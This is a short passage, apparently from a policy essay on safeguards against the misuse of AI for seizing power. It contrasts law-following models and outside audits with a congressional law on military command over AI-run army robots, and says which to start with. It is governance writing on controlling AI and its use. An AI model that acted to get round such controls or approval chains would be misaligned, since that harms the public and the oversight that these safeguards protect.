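Safeguards that apply at every stage can't replace those needed at particular stages. Training models to follow the law doesn't determine how many officers must approve an order, and wide access to AI doesn't give the public control over an army's robots. If time and political attention are limited, developers should probably begin with law-following models and outside audits, which they can introduce within months. Congress should begin with a law on military command, because it could take the longest and would restrain the president, who is best able to block it.
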